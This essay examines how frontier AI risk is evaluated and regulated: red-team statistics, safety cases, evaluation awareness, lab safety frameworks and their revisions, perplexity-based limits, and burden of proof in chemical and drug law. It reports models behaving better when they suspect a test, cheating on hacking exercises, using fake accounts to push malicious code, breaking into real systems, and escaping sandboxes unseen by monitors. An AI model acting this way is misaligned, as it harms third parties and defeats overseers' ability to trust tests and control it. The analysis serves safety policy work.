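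Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose, to use Kaur's invented figures, that an expert team gets past the defences of a dangerous model in 90% of its campaigns and those of an acceptable model in 10%. A single failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. Getting evidence that strong from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely. To measure how often its testers succeed against a dangerous model, a lab has to run the campaign on a model it knows to be dangerous. That model serves as a positive control, like the oestradiol in Tyl's mouse study. According to Kaur, labs routinely build such models but hardly ever report how often their testers succeed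 against them.

Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary, and the paper's harm rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often a frontier model would help a determined bioterrorist. If the rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not make the safer model twice as likely as before, and a lab would need another kind of evidence.

### From a test result to a safety claim

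*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions that must hold for a reassuring test result to support a claim of safety. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Later events have shown ways these assumptions can fail.

A score shows what the model did for these testers in the time they had, and a lab has to assume that this was close to its full ability. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release. That June, METR (2026) quickly tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the model's abilities, and did not find one. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend across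 earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. That judgement seems reasonable, but the tests alone did not establish it.

The tests must also cover the threats that matter. Labs test hacking skill largely because they worry about criminals using the model after its release. Axios reported that during safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative. Even a perfect test of whether safeguards stop malicious customers would not have revealed that risk.

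Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they give it stand-in tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a British government test had cheated on hacking exercises. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut may get a score that overstates its skill at the task. Underestimating a model's ability to do harm is worse for public safety. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, failure on a stand-in task is reassuring only if any model capable of the real harm could also do the task. A model that could cause the harm another way could fail the test and still be dangerous. Drug regulators made a similar mistake with surrogate endpoints when they assumed that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths.

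Test results can become outdated, because better software tools or further training can give a model abilities it lacked when the lab tested it. Labs also use results from one model to predict the next, and those predictions can be wrong. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on how difficult a maths problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40 minutes. A safety argument based on the earlier figure, such as that a model must write down any complicated plan where a monitor can read it, would now be much weaker.

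Barnett and Thiergart think labs may be able to justify some of these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because testers then only have to match what human attackers could do. A model acting on its own, however, might find methods that no person has considered. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make labs publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review the defence, and halt development if it is inadequate. Publication is a modest demand, but they also say that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so a regulator who agreed with them would have to halt frontier development at once.

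### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will accurately describe its behavior during the test but overstate how well it behaves at other times.

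In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

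The 96% figure shows how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it acted on it. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring the latter by examining the model's internal activity during behavioural tests and then having a judge score each transcript. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects how confident it can be in the model's safety. But the blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows only that the results may be off can't tell how far to discount them.

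A simple experiment suggests how one might find out. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These figures come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task, although it had looked almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's deliberate traps.

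Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

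The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's investigators recreated the situation and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. These findings make it harder to excuse the behaviour as confusion. The investigators advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model claims to believe that nothing is real.

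In four other incidents, Claude models had more reason to be confused. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, where they broke into real systems. Anthropic's first search for such cases, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious. A lab that reports no known failures should therefore also report how thoroughly it searched.

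In September 2026 Anthropic cited these few failures when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Newer models then behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improved score is consistent with both explanations, but the improvement should carry over to real use if the training worked and may not if the models had only learned to recognize the test.

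### Cars that knew the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the pattern of speeds. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the gap by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment, and in September 2015 the EPA publicly accused the company of cheating.

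Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% looks similar and has the same practical lesson, that good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators. No AI lab is known to have done anything comparable, and Anthropic asks Claude in its published principles to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test. Awareness of being tested also seems to grow as models become more capable generally, and it isn't a separate piece of code that an inspector could find and order the company to remove.

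The remedy, checking test results against real use, is also harder to apply to AI models. On the road, the researchers could measure the same gases as the laboratory did. An AI lab can likewise compare tests with ordinary use when the behaviour is common, such as cheating on programming tasks. But it can't check its tests for biological weapons risk this way, because it can't wait for a series of real attempts to make such weapons.

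Monitoring a model at work comes closest to testing it in real use, but AISI thinks monitoring is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

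That 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The 45% figure is more relevant to the risk from a model that would try to escape, while the 16% figure better describes how this model usually behaves. Both are correct, so a lab and its critics could each quote the one that suits them. Escapes that required the most complicated actions almost always set off the alarm, so monitoring still has some value as evidence.

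### Safety cases

No single test can show that a model is safe enough, so some labs and researchers have borrowed a method for combining evidence, the safety case, from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and military aviation, healthcare and other fields followed.

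A safety case starts with an overall claim, such as that the system will not cause a catastrophe. It supports that claim with narrower claims about each hazard, and supports each of those with reasons and evidence. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram, so a reader who doubts one test can trace which conclusions depend on it.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report follows this general pattern. It claims that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this conclusion. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. Each sub-claim alone supports only a weaker conclusion, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

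Several modest reasons to think a model is safe can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, that one habit could explain reassuring results across several lines of evidence. Kaur argues mathematically that if a model adopts a single strategy under test, all the tests together can reveal no more than that strategy allows. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

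Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, think that most AI safety cases use the term without following enough of the method. Their main complaint is that work on the case starts too late. Published AI safety cases mostly argue, after a lab has built a model, that tests have not revealed a dangerous problem. They write that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to identify hazards before training begins, record what they did about each one, and keep the case up to date until they retire the model.

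They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence without explaining why it supports the claim. Another influential paper counts only harms that reach billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which makes it unclear when a smaller flaw in a model's goals becomes a hazard. If these habits persist, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

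The AI researchers have a partial answer. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of their papers do discuss training and other stages before release, though in little detail. A more basic reply is that labs train models without specifying most of their abilities and, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, often learn what a model can do only by testing it. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, can predict a good deal about an engine from its design. Relying heavily on late tests may therefore reflect what anyone currently knows how to do. I don't think this is enough to defend the conclusion, though, because an aviation authority would be unlikely to certify an aircraft whose behaviour its designers could not predict.

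To show how a developer can reduce a risk step by step, the York researchers cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that cut the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The same difficulty arises here, because those rates come from tests and some of the improvement could have come from the model recognising them. Starting earlier gives a safety case more kinds of evidence, but someone still has to measure whether each step worked.

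Feakins and colleagues quote Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence than on building a case for safety. This view has some merit, since a person whose job is to argue that a product is safe will tend to notice the evidence that supports the argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, which is what Greenblatt wants. In practice, the outcome probably depends on whether the reader of the case has the power to reject it.

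Even a good safety case leaves some risk. British safety law asks the organisation responsible to reduce that risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a chemical plant, engineers can estimate both the cost and the benefit. But if one possible outcome is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, the harm is so large that almost no precaution looks disproportionate, however small the probability. Feakins and colleagues think the rule still helps because it lets the responsible organisation decide that it has done enough, though for a frontier model that organisation is usually the lab that wants to release it.

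## How do AI labs set and revise their own standards?

Labs write frontier safety frameworks to decide, before they face pressure to meet a launch date, what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. A typical framework sets a capability threshold, a method for determining whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards the lab must then put in place. It also has to specify who makes these decisions and how they can change the rules.

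Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Once a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, the company must maintain protections at least as strong as its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on users who want an exemption from the filters, payments to outsiders who find a way past the filters, and security against theft of the model.

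At Anthropic, staff experts write up the evidence and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors. The board can therefore block changes that would weaken the policy, but it usually learns of the two executives' decision about the risks only after they have made it. However, the board and the trust must both approve going ahead when Anthropic defends it largely on the ground that rivals pose much the same danger anyway.

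### Ruling out a threshold

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic structure but differ in how they show that a model is still below a threshold. The table compares Anthropic's February 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a model is below the threshold | An argument based on whatever tests and expert opinion the company finds relevant | Automated tests with a warning score set beforehand, and deeper studies by experts where needed | "Early warning" tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches the dangerous level |
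| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review councils |
| Allowance for rivals | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | May relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them | Treats its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |

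A lab that sets a warning score before testing will find it harder to explain away a bad result. Google DeepMind's approach also accounts for the possibility that a model's abilities will grow between rounds of tests. But a preset test stops being useful once every new model passes it. Anthropic (2026) reports that this has happened in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. The company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but they don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

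Anthropic originally used preset tests. It dropped them in October 2024 because they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Since then it has had to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on Anthropic but also lets it choose the evidence.

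Anthropic's February 2026 policy asks developers for a "strong argument" that they have contained each danger. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. The company also warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind these assessments, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Developers would then have to consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect.

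On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, so its conclusion about safety didn't depend entirely on a close judgement about the threshold.

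### The first revisions

When Anthropic replaced its original policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. The weak elicitation matters much more than the delay. Anthropic said it would now track such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

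The same revision weakened the threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching that threshold had previously triggered stricter safeguards, but now it would trigger only further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it had first described, did not justify those safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

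Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. On 14 May it changed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time. The exclusion may have been realistic, since employees with broad access are among the hardest thieves to guard against, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

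### Dropping the promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The policy stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

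Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy has one list of measures that it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence had turned out too ambiguous to do so. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, no company could provide some of the safeguards that future models would need on its own. On this last point, Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national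 security agencies.

These reasons don't all support the change equally well. Ambiguous evidence is a good reason to stop relying on a sharp threshold, but Anthropic had been handling ambiguity by applying the safeguards as a precaution, and it could have continued. The argument about impossible safeguards is stronger, since keeping the promise might eventually have forced the company to stop, but the promise was meant to make it stop in that situation.

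Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have nominally kept the promise by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, and it deserves some credit for openly rejecting that option.

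Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Being unsure about its competitors can now release it from the duty to delay, whereas the old rule could require it to stop if it was unsure about its own safeguards.

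Critics thought Anthropic had given up the most valuable part of the policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Critics also asked why any other lab should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses over binding the company in advance.

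The board member was alluding to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, so amending it didn't break the company's own rules. But competition was, from the beginning, the obvious reason it might be tempted to withdraw a commitment. A commitment that the company can withdraw when competition becomes intense protects outsiders much less than they had reason to think.

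### What the new policy left to the company

Anthropic now sets public goals instead of firm commitments, and grades itself on them. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an in-house method that was at least as good as its hundreds of outside bounty hunters at finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was demanding and Anthropic tested it with a real comparison, but the company both designed the comparison and judged the result. Another goal was easier because it only required Anthropic to launch some ambitious security projects. After launching them, Anthropic replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

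By 8 July the rewritten policy had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in under five months. Some changes tightened oversight. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside review of its risk reports.

In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May to track the danger more closely. By September it covered models that could stand in for a few world-leading specialists, a standard that sounds harder to meet. Under the February wording, Anthropic would have had more trouble placing Mythos 5 below the threshold in June, given how much it thought the model could help well-resourced attackers, though it could still have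 argued that the damage would not be so extreme.

Anthropic also clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company was evidently still willing to pause after abandoning the promise. However, other labs and governments can't plan around a voluntary pause as they could around a reliable promise, because Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

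### Judgement calls on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much a lab still has to decide even with a framework in place. Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and was harder to supervise than its predecessor. Labs often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found this method substantially less effective for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

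OpenAI released Astra with restrictions. OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that the model's most advanced hacking abilities would go first to a group of testers and then to people defending computer systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also offered reassurances about monitoring. OpenAI said that the worrying results had come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, and that it had found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text. It also said that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in broader tests.

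The last of these is the best evidence, insofar as testers could judge the violations from what the model did. The absence of hidden reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model good at evading monitors would also be good at hiding its reasoning from investigators. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to OpenAI's claims about hidden reasoning and argues that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. OpenAI itself concluded that labs need ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely only on its written reasoning.

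When OpenAI released Astra, it accepted the risk that the model could plan sabotage without leaving visible signs. Holding it back would have kept customers on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes as less safe with harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones, and defenders would have waited longer for a powerful tool. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely the model is to try to deceive its monitors without being pushed to, and a test that pushes it to do so can't measure that.

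OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and had to correct parts of it on 9 September. The amended card clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. It also clarifies how one test, which tempts the model to misbehave, relates to that training and to the break-in at Hugging Face. This matters because a model trained on similar temptations may pass the test without behaving well in other situations. OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

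Even scoring a test requires testers to judge whether it is worse to overstate a model's ability or to understate it. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions about dangerous biology correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses the other 30. If testers count refusals as failures, it scores 50%. If they leave refusals out, it scores 71%, and if they count them as successes, 80%. Counting them as successes is the cautious choice when a lab wants to show that a model lacks an ability, since an attacker might get past the refusals. But it can overstate the model's ability and lead the lab to block legitimate research. It also distorts comparisons between models, because a new model that refuses more often will seem to know more biology.

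### A common yardstick

Each lab writes its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the labs' claims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that all of them could use in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He also published OpenAI's own results, although they would help competitors see where the company stood.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one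 half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what these abilities will be and thinks labs may not yet be testing for them. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be finding a replacement for reading the chain of thought.

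This would avoid a weakness of capability thresholds, which only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. It would also be better than a limit on computing power. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power. A limit on computing power would miss those gains, which do show up in the loss.

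The labs would first have to agree on how to calculate loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Only the second would hit a limit of 0.70, although it is no better at predicting text. Labs could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same passages.

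Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

Loss misses much of what makes recent models capable. After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. As a surrogate endpoint for capability, loss ranks these last two models in the wrong order, so a limit on loss would have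 stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests how large this gap might be. Among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capability still rose over time at about 52% of the overall pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading labs' models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially since labs under a limit would put more effort into the remaining ways to improve. Even so, halving the pace would be a large effect for a single rule, so the result suggests that the limit is incomplete rather than useless.

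Kaplan's second objection is that labs could cheat with almost no downside by changing a model's training to worsen its loss but not its abilities. This objection is serious because a lab near the limit would have a strong incentive to look for such changes, and outsiders would need detailed access to its training to notice them.

The third concern is that a limit would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models are trained, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

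Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer one measure over another, but Kaplan's main examples are OpenAI's models, and the first objection holds whatever Anthropic's motives are. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures related to the third, on how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The first two additions require tests of the finished model, so they would bring back weak elicitation and evaluation awareness, problems that a measure of raw text prediction largely avoids.

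## Must a lab prove its model safe, or must the government prove it dangerous?

Labs can argue for years about how to measure a model, but governments have to decide what to do about models before anyone has measured their dangers well. The outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. An untested product stays off the market if the company must prove it safe, but stays on sale if the government must prove it dangerous.

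Chemical regulation shows how much this matters, because the United States and Europe regulated many of the same substances under very different rules.

### Who had to test industrial chemicals?

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the American market when the EPA began reviewing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Companies could keep selling them without new tests. The EPA could order tests on a chemical only if it found that existing data were too thin to judge the danger, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or was reaching people or the environment in large amounts. In practice, the agency often needed evidence of a risk before it could require companies to test for it. Each order also needed a formal rule, which could take years and which companies could challenge in court.

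By 2009 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full set of basic toxicity tests for 7% of them and no such tests for 43%.

A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but didn't have to test it first. Only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety tests. Voluntary testing was also risky for a company, because the law required it to report any results that pointed to a substantial risk.

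Banning a chemical was even harder. The EPA spent ten years building its case against asbestos, a known cause of cancer, and banned most uses of it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 on the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more tests. The rule covers both old and new chemicals, though companies had until 2018 to finish registering the old ones. By then they had registered about 21,500 substances.

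That number isn't directly comparable with the American 200, because the EPA's figure counts only chemicals for which it demanded tests, while many REACH files rely on old studies, estimates, and tests of similar substances. The European Chemicals Agency has also found important gaps in most of the files it checked closely, although it tends to pick files that look weak. Even so, European regulators now have basic files on thousands of chemicals they used to know very little about.

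Under REACH, companies must produce data on their chemicals, but they can sell most of them without approval once the agency has checked that the registration is complete. They need permission only for uses of certain especially hazardous substances. Authorities who want to restrict a chemical usually still have to show that its risk is unacceptable.

In 2016 Congress moved American law in the same direction. The EPA can now order tests when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be risky. A company with a new chemical must wait for the EPA to decide whether the chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk, and the EPA must restrict the chemical if it has too little information to decide. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, which the asbestos ban had failed to meet. For chemicals already on sale, the EPA still has to establish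 the risk.

Drug companies must both run the trials and persuade the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why this produces so much evidence. The agency usually demands more than companies would demand of themselves, so they run more tests. They also want to keep the agency's trust, because their future profits depend on drugs it has yet to approve. After a drug is approved, the company has less reason to hurry with follow-up studies. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their 85 commitments to run such studies.

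| Law | What a company must do before selling | Who loses if the evidence is unclear | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, 1976 | Notify the EPA of a new chemical | The EPA | Required tests on fewer than 200 of 62,000 old chemicals by 2009 |
| US chemicals law since 2016 | Wait for the EPA's decision on a new chemical | The company for new chemicals, the EPA for old ones | The EPA can order tests without first finding a risk |
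| REACH | Register the chemical with safety data | Mostly the authorities | Files on about 21,500 substances by 2018, many with gaps |
| US drug law | Win approval on the basis of trials | The company | Extensive trials before approval, many unfinished studies afterwards |

These figures show that companies produce much more evidence when they can't sell without it. But we can't tell from them which system left people healthier, and strict drug rules harm patients when they delay a good drug.

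### Should governments wait for evidence?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom wanted a policy based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had told him in a letter that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

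Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should write new rules only after they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The comparison is sensible, because restricting a model does little good if a library book gives the same help. OpenAI's framework includes a similar comparison with the tools available in 2021. But Casado makes understanding marginal risk a condition for regulating at all. This puts the burden of proof on the government, when the company that built a new model holds most of the evidence about it.

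Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments make evidence harder to get if they demand too much of it before acting. Companies disclose what suits them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, sometimes threatened its users. Other researchers could have learned from a report on the cause, but Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing one. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down their products' dangers, because a plaintiff could use the documents in court. American chemical companies had a similar reason not to run tests.

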